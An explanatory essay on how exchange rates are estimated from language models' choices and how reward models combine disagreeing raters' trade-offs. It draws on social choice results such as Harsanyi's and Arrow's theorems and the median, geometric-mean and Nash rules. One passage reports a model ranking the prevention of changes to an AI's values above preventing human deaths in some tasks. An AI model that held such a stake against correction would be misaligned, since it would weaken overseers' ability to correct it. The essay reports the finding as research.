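With a slope of 0.5 and an error of 0.5, if the estimate is ten American lives, the true value could be 3.7 or 27. An error in the slope distorts the estimate more the further the quantity is from one. If the true slope is 0.5 and the estimated slope is 0.45, a true rate of 10 is estimated as 13, and a true rate of 1,000 as about 2,150.

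Mazeika and colleagues excluded goods whose utilities fitted the curve with a mean squared error above 0.05. A good could therefore be included even if its utilities typically lay 0.22 from its curve, which at a slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in quantity. The curve may be more accurate than the individual points because it averages over several quantities, but every exchange rate combines the errors of two curves.

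They also checked that the utilities stayed consistent across changes in language, wording, punctuation and option labels, and when the question followed a long software task. The correlations were high, but exchange rates can be very unstable even when the correlation across all outcomes is high. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1.5, and rewording the question moves each good's whole curve up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the old and new utilities would be 0.98. At a slope of 0.5, the exchange rate between two goods would typically change by a factor of 2.3.

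### The same choice in a different task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task as well as the wording. The model had to pick an option while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The study collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models across two experiments.

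In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature. Chance alone would produce a rate of about 5% at the usual significance threshold.

The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, as expected for a list that ranges from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. The order within a single category was less stable. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was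 a video script, and for none in the other three versions.

Trhlik and colleagues compared the largest and smallest exchange rates across the five versions. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest on average across the models, ranging from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the value of a life relative to a large sum of money, the largest was 1.89 times the smallest. Some of this spread would appear even if the task had no effect, because noise alone would make the five estimates differ. If each estimate had a random error of about 20%, the largest would be about 1.6 times the smallest on average.

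Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently, so these figures do not show how far the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life would move. They set the utility of one outcome, "no change", to zero. Their rate between A and B is |μ(A) / μ(B)|, which compares how far each outcome's utility is from that of no change. This ratio does not depend on the arbitrary unit of utility, but it gives a quantity at which the model is indifferent only if utility rises in proportion to quantity.

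The invented utilities below show how much the two definitions can differ. The last column assumes a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5.

| Task | One American life | One Japanese life | Ratio of utilities | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| School essay | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The ratio of utilities changes by a third between the tasks, while the number of lives almost triples. The median of 2.47 would understate the problem in this example, but it could overstate it if the curves were steeper. Similarly, a life with 1.5 times the utility of $1 million is not worth $1.5 million if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

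The ratio also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If A has a utility of 1 and B's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the rate doubles from 10 to 20. If B's utility then falls to −0.05, the rate stays at 20, because taking the absolute value removes the sign that shows B has gone from good to bad. The outcomes included gaining or owing a single dollar, whose utilities are presumably close to that of no change. Small denominators could explain why the largest rate was at least 38 times the smallest for the most unstable 5% of pairs. The median is less affected, as are the comparisons with money, which used sums of $1 million and $100 million.

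Trhlik and colleagues do not claim to know why the task matters. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what would suit the post, as a person might when writing for someone else. Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because the neutral version's rankings differed from the others more than any version's except Reddit's. Mazeika and colleagues' questions resembled the neutral version. When Murthy and colleagues explicitly told commercial models to be informative or to be kind, the weights also moved, and by more than they had for people with the same goals.

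### Estimating a trade-off directly

A researcher can measure an exchange rate without the utility scale or the logarithmic curve by varying an offer until the model's choice changes. Mazeika and colleagues did this for time by offering $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. They used the same logistic fit as for a single rater to find the future sum that the model treats as equal to $1,000 today. The same design could check the ten-to-one rate for lives by comparing one Japanese life with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 American lives.

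Buchanan and Foster estimated a trade-off between risk and return. They gave each portfolio the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is here the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The coefficient β measures aversion to risk and is the ratio of two fitted weights. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. If the standard deviation of a portfolio with an expected return of 5% rose from 20% to 30%, the expected return would have to rise to 6.6% for Qwen3 to be indifferent to the change, and to 12.1% for Ministral. Buchanan and Foster also used further training to move the β of a small Llama model close to two values they had picked in advance.

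Two studies from 2026 measure willingness to pay. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the model books a hotel room for a user by choosing between two rooms in each of 240 pairs. The rooms differ in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and other features. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for that feature. The table compares some of the results, in Hong Kong dollars, with values from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 study of hotel guests.

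| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Reusens and colleagues use the guests' values as a reference rather than a standard of correctness. The models' values for club access may be high partly because the prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. Without those words, Llama's value fell from 1,874 to 864. Some decrease is reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one with unknown benefits. But the result also suggests that a hotel could raise a model's valuation by describing a feature at greater length.

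Information about the user had larger effects. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, Gemini's value for club access rose tenfold. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the value reached HK$92,562. An assistant should take such information into account, but HK$92,562 is not a credible price. The rooms differed in price by at most HK$1,600, so none of the choices tested a trade-off that large. The estimate is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, which was close to zero because price had almost no effect on the choices. Llama's value for club access, HK$1,874, also exceeds the largest price difference between rooms.

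When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. No willingness-to-pay value fits these choices, just as no value of k fits the fact-checker who puts accuracy before everything else. Reusens and colleagues also tested four smaller models but left them out of the main results because these models tended to pick the first room regardless of its features or appeared to prefer higher prices.

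Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, took their questions from a published survey on water quality in American rivers. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that the household would pay for through an annual tax for five years. They tested ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, three household incomes and nine clean-up plans, and collected ten independent votes for each combination, for a total of 16,200 votes across six models.

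Some models hardly responded to the tax. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, produced ordinary demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0% and 8%, respectively, at the top price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the plan concerned a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it concerned the household's own watershed.

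A model with a flat curve may still produce a price when asked for one. In an earlier round, the researchers asked four models for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it later voted yes every time to a $3,000 tax on a household with a lower income. Letting Haiku reason before answering multiplied its figures by 2.8.

Economists also check whether people would pay at least as much for more of a good. A plan for the whole study region includes the local watershed and much more, so it should be worth at least as much as the local plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the regional plan less in five of the eight comparisons that the researchers could score. At an income of $35,000, for example, Sonnet 4.5 valued one regional plan at $919 a year and the local version at $1,620. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such test. The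 same check would be useful for valuations of lives, where a nearly flat curve can produce an extreme exchange rate.

A model can pass these tests and still give the wrong numbers. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's about six times. Raising the income from $35,000 to $75,000 multiplied the two models' values by roughly 2 to 5, a much stronger response than surveys of people usually find. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass every test by recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers. That rule would give a consistent exchange rate but involve little weighing of the plan itself.

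### What a credible measurement must report

The published exchange rates between lives come from GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. Like all the other models in Mazeika and colleagues' study, it dates from 2024 or earlier. The commercial models that Murthy and colleagues tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, are also several generations old. Trhlik and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5. In these studies, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra appear only in the water-quality survey, and their good results there do not show how they would trade one country's lives for another's.

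Anyone who repeats the measurement on a current model should report the exact version and the date. Alexander and Kling could reach the two newest models only under undated names, so a later run might test a different model without anyone noticing. The report should also include the full prompt, with the task and any information about the user, and state whether the model could reason before answering. If a rate is meant to apply to more than one task, the researcher has to measure it in more than one.

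A paper that reports a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life should also state the number of lives at which the rate holds and give an uncertainty interval. The interval should account for the whole procedure, including the fitted slope, and not only the noise in the utilities. The paper should show the raw choice shares at each quantity, with the options presented in both orders, so that readers can see whether the choices ever split evenly within the range of offers or whether the rate was extrapolated from the fitted curve. If the slope is not clearly different from zero, the paper should say that the choices do not determine a rate.

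Finally, a model's stated choices may not predict what it does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this in a limited way by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Because the models still only said what they would do, a better test would give a model a real budget and compare its purchases with the exchange rates implied by its earlier stated choices.

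## Whether a group's indifference point requires comparing utilities between people

Each indifference point discussed so far belongs to one chooser, either a person or a language model. Developers usually train a single reward model for all their raters, and when the raters disagree, the model's exchange rates settle the trade-offs between raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that this happens implicitly and hides how the disagreement was resolved.

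The three raters in the running example have k = 1, 2 and 9, so they would accept up to 100, 200 and 900 extra words to correct an error. A developer who wants one rate for all three must either calculate that rate from these numbers alone or decide how much each rater's gains and losses count.

Some facts about the group don't require that decision. Each k comes from one rater's choices, so comparing a k of 9 with a k of 1 compares two rates, not two people's utilities. The rater with k = 9 doesn't necessarily care more about errors and may instead mind long answers less. The developer can also report how the rates are distributed, for example that two of the three raters would accept 150 extra words to correct an error and one would accept 500.

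The Pareto condition, which requires the group to prefer one answer to another whenever every rater does, narrows the group's rate further. At a rate of 9.5, the group would choose a corrected answer that is 920 words longer, although all three raters prefer the short one. At a rate of 0.5, it would refuse a correction that adds 80 words, although all three would accept it. The group's rate K must therefore lie between 1 and 9, inclusive. A stronger version of the condition also applies when some raters prefer an answer and the rest are indifferent, and it rules out 1 and 9 themselves.

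### The weights in a weighted sum

The most common way to choose a rate within this range is to add up the raters' utilities, with a positive weight cᵢ for each rater. Since uᵢ = sᵢ(kᵢe − w), the group's utility is

U = Σ cᵢuᵢ = e Σ cᵢsᵢkᵢ − w Σ cᵢsᵢ.

Correcting one error at the cost of w hundred words leaves U unchanged when

w = K = Σ cᵢsᵢkᵢ / Σ cᵢsᵢ.

The group's rate is a weighted average of the individual rates, where rater i's rate has weight cᵢsᵢ. The table gives K for three sets of weights.

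| c₁s₁, c₂s₂, c₃s₃ | Group rate, in words per error |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 400 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 250 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 650 |

The product cᵢsᵢ is how much a hundred words of padding for rater i lowers the group's total. The second row therefore assumes that padding is four times as bad when the rater with k = 1 reads it. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, and we cannot test it by looking at the raters' choices between answers. Doubling one rater's utilities changes no preferences, but we then have to halve that rater's c to keep K the same.

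Setting every c to 1 still compares utilities between raters. If the three raters had choice scales of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, K would be 250 words, because the first rater chooses more consistently and so counts four times as much as each of the others. No set of products is obviously neutral either. Equal products make a hundred words count the same for everyone, but make an error count nine times as much for the rater with k = 9 as for the rater with k = 1.

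Every number strictly between 1 and 9 is the group's rate for some set of positive weights. Until someone fixes the products, the developer can learn only the Pareto range from the weighted sum.

### The median rate

A majority vote depends only on the individual rates. At fewer than 200 extra words, the raters with k = 2 and k = 9 prefer the corrected answer. At more than 200, the raters with k = 1 and k = 2 prefer the short one. The majority therefore makes the same choices as the rater with k = 2, the median rate. The majority also follows the median rate for any other odd number of raters whose utilities have this form.

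The median also discourages exaggeration. If the rater with k = 9 claimed a rate of 100, the mean would rise from 4 to 34, but the median would still be 2. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Brill and Freeman, 2015) gives this as a reason to prefer the median when people vote on a trade-off, such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as burning a gallon of gasoline.

When raters report a range instead of a number, a version of the rule takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. If the rater whose preferences have a gap from 150 to 300 words replaced the rater with k = 2, the group's range would be 150 to 300 words. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that, for an odd number of people, this is the only rule that is efficient, treats everyone alike and never rewards a false report. No rule has all three properties when the number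 of people is even.

The median does not rely on a hidden comparison of utilities between raters. It depends only on how many raters favour a trade, regardless of how much each would gain or lose. A weighted sum could also give K = 2, but only if a hundred words of padding counted seven times as much for the rater with k = 1 as for the rater with k = 9. If the highest rate were 20 instead of 9, the median would still be 2 but the ratio would have to be 18, so no fixed comparison between these raters explains the rule.

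Proposals for evaluating reward models don't always distinguish counting raters from averaging their utilities. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) models raters as in the running example, with a fixed weight on each feature of a text. Its version of the majority condition, however, averages the raters' reward differences instead of counting raters. If our three raters have equal scales, their differences at 300 extra words are −2, −1 and 6. The average favours the corrected answer, although two of the three raters prefer the short one. This average depends on the raters' units, so the condition requires comparing utilities between raters, which a head count does not.

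With three qualities, the median trade-offs can be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three new raters judge errors, useful sources and length. The first values correcting an error, adding a source and cutting 100 words equally. The second values correcting an error as much as adding two sources, and adding a source as much as cutting 400 words. The third values correcting an error as much as adding four sources, and adding a source as much as cutting 200 words.

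The three raters treat one error as worth 1, 2 and 4 sources, with a median of 2. They treat one source as worth 100, 400 and 200 words, with a median of 200. Multiplying the two medians makes an error worth 400 words. But multiplying each rater's own rates makes an error worth 100, 800 and 800 words, with a median of 800.

Suppose an editor has time to make one of three improvements to a draft. The table shows how much each rater values each improvement, using that rater's value for a hundred-word cut as the unit.

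| Rater | Correct one error | Add three sources | Cut 700 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Third | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The first and second raters prefer the sources to the correction, the first and third prefer the cut to the sources, and the second and third prefer the correction to the cut. Whichever improvement the editor makes, a majority would have preferred another. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's choices form a cycle, so no reward function can match all three of those choices. This matters in practice because Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the judgments on each pair of responses to the majority's verdict before training.

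Conitzer and colleagues found the same inconsistency in rates between gasoline, trash and cleared forest. They also found that a group's rate can depend on how a good is divided into parts. Suppose a gallon of gasoline harms both the climate and energy independence, and three voters value these harms at 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 1 and 1 bags of trash. The median for each harm is 1, so adding the medians gives 2 bags per gallon. But the voters' totals are 3, 3 and 2, so the median of a direct vote is 3 bags. Someone who splits "accuracy" into several criteria on a rubric could change the group's rate in the same way.

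One repair is to require consistent rates and choose those closest to the raters' own. In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) show that the result depends on how one measures distance. In their example, adding up the plain differences sets a gallon of gasoline at 1.5 bags of trash. Measuring forest in square centimetres instead of square metres changes that rate to 2 bags, even though the units for gasoline and trash stay the same. Adding up differences between the logarithms of the rates removes this dependence on units. They prove that no other rule of this type both removes it in a strong sense and gives the median rate when there are two goods.

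The logarithmic rule doesn't always give a single answer. For the three raters in the table, an error could be worth two to four sources and a source 200 to 400 words, and all such combinations are equally close to the raters' rates as long as an error is worth no more than 800 words. In *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019) suggest using this rule beyond environmental policy, in AI systems that must combine people's moral judgments, such as how much to value the life of a 20-year-old relative to that of a 50-year-old.

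### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product. For rates of 1, 2 and 9 hundred words per error, it is the cube root of 18, or about 2.62 hundred words (262 words) per error. Group rates computed this way are always consistent with one another, because the geometric mean of a product is the product of the geometric means. In the three-quality example, an error is worth two sources, a source is worth 200 words, and an error is worth 400 words, as the first two rates imply.

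There is also a reason to regard it as the only candidate. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, studies how a society should trade improvements in one person's life against improvements in another's, when people have different views on the matter. With at least three people, he proves that the geometric mean of their rates is the only rule that meets three conditions. Applied to raters and the qualities of an answer, the conditions are:

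- Independence: the group's rate between two qualities depends only on the raters' rates between those two.
- Unanimity: if all raters have the same rates, the group has them too.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which rater has which rates.

Let f be the rule that turns a list of individual rates into a group rate. The group's rate between errors and sources, times its rate between sources and words, must equal its rate between errors and words. So if we multiply two lists rater by rater, f of the resulting list must equal the product of f of each original list. For example, (2, 4, 8) is (2, 1, 1) times (1, 4, 1) times (1, 1, 8), so f splits into one factor per rater. By anonymity, each factor is the same function g. If all n raters have the rate t, unanimity requires g(t)ⁿ = t, so g(t) is the nth root of t and f is the geometric mean.

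Unfortunately, the rule can break the Pareto condition. Suppose one rater values a unit of each of three qualities at (1, 1, 1), and another values them at (1, 4, 16). The geometric mean is (1, 2, 4). Now consider a change that adds five units of the first quality, removes five of the second and adds one of the third. Its value is

- 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 for the first rater,
- 5 − 20 + 16 = 1 for the second rater,
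- 5 − 10 + 4 = −1 for the group.

The group rejects the change even though both raters want it. The group's rate between any two qualities lies between the two raters' rates, but with three qualities that is not enough to prevent such a rejection. The group's valuation as a whole has to be a weighted sum of the raters' valuations. Any weighted sum that values the first two qualities at 1 and 2 must value the third at 6, and the group would accept the change if it valued the third at 6 instead of 4. The logarithmic rule does not prevent the problem, because (1, 2, 4) is one of its equally good answers for these two raters.

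Dropping anonymity allows weighted geometric means, in which rater i's rate is raised to the power tᵢ and the exponents add up to 1. This doesn't help much, because a weighted geometric mean that always respects the Pareto condition copies one rater. Suppose rater i has the valuation (1, 4, 16) and everyone else has (1, 1, 1). The group's valuation is then (1, 4ᵗ, 16ᵗ), with t = tᵢ. This is a weighted sum of the two individual valuations, as the Pareto condition requires, only if t is 0 or 1. The same holds for every rater, so one exponent must be 1 and the others 0.

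Mori accepts the violation. In his setting, people have preferences about one another's lives, and he argues that society should defer to each person on matters that affect only that person, even when this overrides a unanimous preference. This defence is much less persuasive for the Panama answers, because errors and padding don't affect only one person.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto condition thus leads back to weighted sums, and John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for them. In Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he applied the condition to gambles. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

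1. The group's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If every individual finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also finds it strictly better, the group does as well.

The conclusion is that the group ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, with positive weights.

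The third premise implies that two gambles are equally good for the group if each rater's expected utility is the same under both. The group's expected utility is therefore some function F of the raters' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each rater's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles, and by the first premise so is the group's. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages, so F must be linear. The third premise also implies that the weights in F are positive, because the group must be better off when one rater gains and nobody loses.

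Critics have questioned each premise. A rater who cannot rank some answers violates the second premise, but a similar result still holds. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a 2015 theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon in which each rater has a set of possible utility functions. Under the Pareto condition, every utility function the group may use is a weighted sum of functions from the raters' sets.

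Peter Diamond objected to the first premise in 1967. If two people need the same indivisible good, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright. But if the group is indifferent about who gets the good, expected utility theory requires it to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the good to either person outright.

The third premise can give too much weight to people's mistakes. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont's argument that people's factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference as their tastes. For example, a rater who wrongly believes the Panama Canal opened in 1912 would count the correct date as an error.

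Even if we accept all three premises, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. For our three raters, every K strictly between 1 and 9 is consistent with the premises. We can write Harsanyi's result as an unweighted sum, but only by rescaling each rater's utility function by its weight, which moves the weights into the units. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

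Some extra conditions restrict the weights without fixing them. One is that if two separate groups of raters both prefer an answer, the combined group must prefer it too. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) shows that, under this condition and some further assumptions, each person's weight depends only on that person and their own preferences. A rater's weight could not change because others joined the group, but it could still be any positive number.

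Mori would obtain the weights by asking people how they trade one person's gains against another's. But he warns that the weights would reflect people's prejudices, and that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with none.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even to one person. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility describes how someone chooses between gambles, and it may not measure how well off they are. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, because people are cautious about risking it. Two people could have well-being of 0 and 100, or of 36 and 49. The first outcome has more total well-being (100 against 85), but the second has more total utility (13 against 10). Under Harsanyi's theorem, the group adds up utilities, so it would choose the second outcome, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being would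 choose the first.

Harsanyi replied that if Sen agreed to choose policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves concedes that this reply misses the point, but she thinks Harsanyi can be defended on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out one exact numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no fact about whether the difference was twice as large as some other difference. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to use choices under risk to make such words precise, and the remaining dispute is about language.

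Her argument may be right about the history of utilitarianism, but it gives a developer little help because it concerns the scale for one person, and she deliberately sets aside comparisons between people. Also, a reward model's scale comes from raters' consistency rather than from choices under risk, and Harsanyi's theorem does not imply that consistent raters should count for more.

### Arrow's theorem and kinds of comparability

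Kenneth Arrow had already shown in 1951 how little a group can do with rankings alone. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on systems that serve many people, states the result for rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
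- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

In the editing example, majority voting meets the three conditions but produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The result for weighted geometric means is similar, because the Pareto condition and pair-by-pair treatment again meant that one rater alone determined the group's result.

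The median rate for errors and length doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. Our three raters all have utilities of the form kᵢe − w, up to a choice of unit, and majority voting among an odd number of such raters never produces a cycle. This result depends on the assumed form of the raters' utilities. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that collective decisions are hopeless, since which conditions matter depends on the decision.

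Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result holds even with cardinal utilities if each person's utilities have their own unit and zero point. Information that links one person's scale to another's helps. Sen distinguished kinds of comparability by which changes to the utility functions preserve all the meaningful information. The more changes are allowed, the less information the group's trade-off rate can depend on.

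| What can be compared | Changes that lose no information | What the group's rate can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiply each rater's utilities by a different positive number and add a different constant | The individual rates kᵢ |
| Units | Multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, and add a different constant for each rater | The rates and the relative sizes of gains and losses |
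| Levels | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities | The rates and who is worse off than whom |

If raters' utilities are measured in comparable units, it makes sense to say that a hundred extra words bother one rater twice as much as another. The products cᵢsᵢ are then no longer arbitrary, and the developer can calculate a meaningful weighted sum. Giving everyone's gains equal weight still requires an ethical judgment.

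If utility levels can be compared between people but units cannot, the group can favour the person who is worst off, as John Rawls proposed. As long as the same rater is worst off before and after a small change, the group's rate is that rater's k. The rate is 900 words per error if the worst-off rater has k = 9, and 100 if that rater has k = 1. It can therefore jump when a different rater becomes the worst off.

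Multiplying utilities instead of adding them seems to avoid the need for comparable units. The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain over a baseline. If we double one person's utilities, every product doubles, so the ranking of options doesn't change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses the Nash product for this reason to measure how much is lost when people act selfishly. In one of the paper's games, tripling a player's payoffs changes nobody's behaviour, but it raises the loss ratio from 1.5 to 1.625 when utilities are added. The ratio stays the same when they are multiplied.

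The product avoids Arrow's result by letting the ranking of two options depend on a third, the baseline. The choice of baseline affects the group's exchange rate. Suppose the current answer has two fewer errors than the reference answer and a hundred more words. If the reference answer is the baseline, the three raters' gains are 1, 3 and 17 times sᵢ. For small further changes, the rule weights each kᵢ by sᵢ divided by the gain, so the unit cancels and the group's rate is 158 words per error. Adding a thousand words of padding to the baseline raises the rate to 282. The developer therefore has to justify the choice of baseline instead of comparing the raters' units.

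### What can be estimated without comparisons

For two qualities, a developer can estimate the distribution of individual rates, including the median, the other percentiles and the share of raters who would accept a particular trade, without comparing utilities between raters. The estimate doesn't require a k for every rater. A fact-checker who would accept any number of words to correct an error belongs at the top of the distribution, and the median is still finite as long as such people are a minority.

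The Pareto range is much harder to estimate, although it requires no more information in principle. It depends on the two most extreme raters, so adding people can only widen it, and one such fact-checker removes its upper limit. Errors in the individual estimates also widen the estimated range. Suppose a hundred raters all have a true rate of 200 words per error, and the developer estimates each rate with a standard error of 100 words. The lowest and highest estimates would typically be about −50 and 450, so the raters would appear to disagree seriously even though they all have the same rate. The median of the estimates would have a standard error of only about 13 words.

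The developer doesn't always need a precise estimate of each rater's k. If raters answered without noise, the developer could offer each of them one trade and count how many accepted. With noisy answers, that count also depends on how consistently each rater chooses, so the developer needs repeated choices from the same people to separate their consistency from their k.

For three or more qualities, the developer can still estimate each rater's full set of trade-off rates and count how many raters favour any given change. Combining the medians for separate pairs of qualities may produce inconsistent rates. The geometric mean gives consistent rates without requiring utility comparisons between raters, but the developer would have to check whether it recommends any changes that every rater opposes.

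None of these quantities is enough to determine whether a change does more good than harm when some raters gain and others lose. Ng makes a similar distinction for economics in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. He says that people's demand for goods and the conditions for Pareto efficiency can be analysed without comparing utilities between people, but questions of distribution can't. He defends making these comparisons, with the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a possible common unit. For the Panama answers, a median of 200 words means that two of the three raters would reject a longer correction. A developer would have to show that a hundred extra words are equally bad for all three raters before claiming that a rate of 400 words maximises their total utility.

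## Combining a separate reward function for each rater

A developer who has fitted a separate reward function for each rater must still put the functions on one scale before adding them. The three raters have utilities sᵢ(kᵢe − w). The group's rate is the average of their k values (1, 2 and 9), weighted by how much utility each rater loses from a hundred extra words on the common scale, so the scaling method determines the weights.

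### Choosing the unit

The simplest rule picks one good as the numeraire, the common unit for everyone's utility. If length is the numeraire, a hundred extra words cost each rater one unit. The weights are then equal and the group's rate is (1 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4, or 400 words per error. If errors are the numeraire, correcting one error is worth one unit to each rater. The weights become 1, 1/2 and 1/9, and the rate is

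3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/9) ≈ 1.86,

or 186 words per error. A correction that adds 300 words raises the total on the first scale and lowers it on the second, although the raters' choices are the same.

Range scaling avoids singling out one good. The developer divides each rater's utility by the gap between the best and the worst available answers, so that everyone's utility covers a range of the same length. Suppose answers can correct up to one error and add up to 1,000 words. The best answer corrects the error without extra words, and the worst leaves the error and adds 1,000 words. Measured in hundreds of words, the gap is kᵢ + 10, which is 11, 12 and 19 for the three raters. The group's rate is

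(1/11 + 2/12 + 9/19) / (1/11 + 1/12 + 1/19) ≈ 3.22.

If answers add at most 200 words, the gaps are 3, 4 and 11, and the rate is 2.45. In general, the rate moves towards 400 words as the range of lengths grows and towards 186 as the range shrinks.

This dependence can reverse a decision. When answers have at most 300 extra words, the rate is about 263 words per error, so the group prefers the short answer with the error to a corrected answer that is 300 words longer. Suppose the language model also produces uncorrected answers with 1,000 words of padding. All three raters rank these last, but including them raises the rate to 322, so the group now prefers the corrected answer.

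Variance scaling divides each rater's utility by its standard deviation over a sample of answers, so a single extreme answer matters less. Suppose half the answers in the sample correct the error, and length varies independently with a standard deviation of 100 words. The standard deviation of kᵢe − w is then √(kᵢ²/4 + 1), which is 1.12, 1.41 and 4.61 for the three raters, and the group's rate is 234 words per error. If the standard deviation of length is 300 words instead, the group's rate is 316 words per error.

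The sample can also favour particular raters. Suppose corrected answers are on average 180 words longer than uncorrected ones, while the overall standard deviation of length is still 100 words. For the rater with k = 2, the extra words almost cancel the benefit of the correction, so this rater's utility hardly varies. Dividing by its small standard deviation gives this rater eight times the weight of the rater with k = 9, and the group's rate falls to 206. Whitfill and Slocum used variance scaling, dividing each labeler's stated payments by the standard deviation of those payments.

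Without that division, payments like those in their CardinalPrefs dataset would make money the common unit. If rater i would pay mᵢ dollars to avoid a hundred extra words, the group's rate is Σ mᵢkᵢ / Σ mᵢ. This is 400 words if all three would pay the same amount. But suppose the extra words annoy all three equally, one rater has four times as much money as each of the others, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth. The richer rater would then pay four times as much to avoid them. The group's rate would be 650 words if the richer rater has k = 9 and 250 if that rater has k = 1. The developer could correct for this by multiplying each payment by the value of a dollar to that rater, but estimating that value requires a comparison between people, which using money was supposed to avoid.

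### Multiplying gains and protecting the worst-off

The Nash product, which multiplies the raters' gains over a baseline, gives the same rate whatever unit each rater's utility has. If gᵢ = kᵢe − w is rater i's gain in hundreds of words, the rate is

K = Σ (kᵢ / gᵢ) / Σ (1 / gᵢ),

so a rater with a small gain has a large weight.

This makes the group's rate depend on the answer from which we measure a further change. The baseline here is the short answer with the error. At an answer that corrects the error without adding words, the gains are 1, 2 and 9, and K is 1.86, which equals the rate with errors as the numeraire. If the corrected answer is 50 words longer, the gains are 0.5, 1.5 and 8.5, and K is 1.58. As the added length approaches 100 words, the first rater's gain approaches zero and the group's rate approaches that rater's own rate of 100 words per error.

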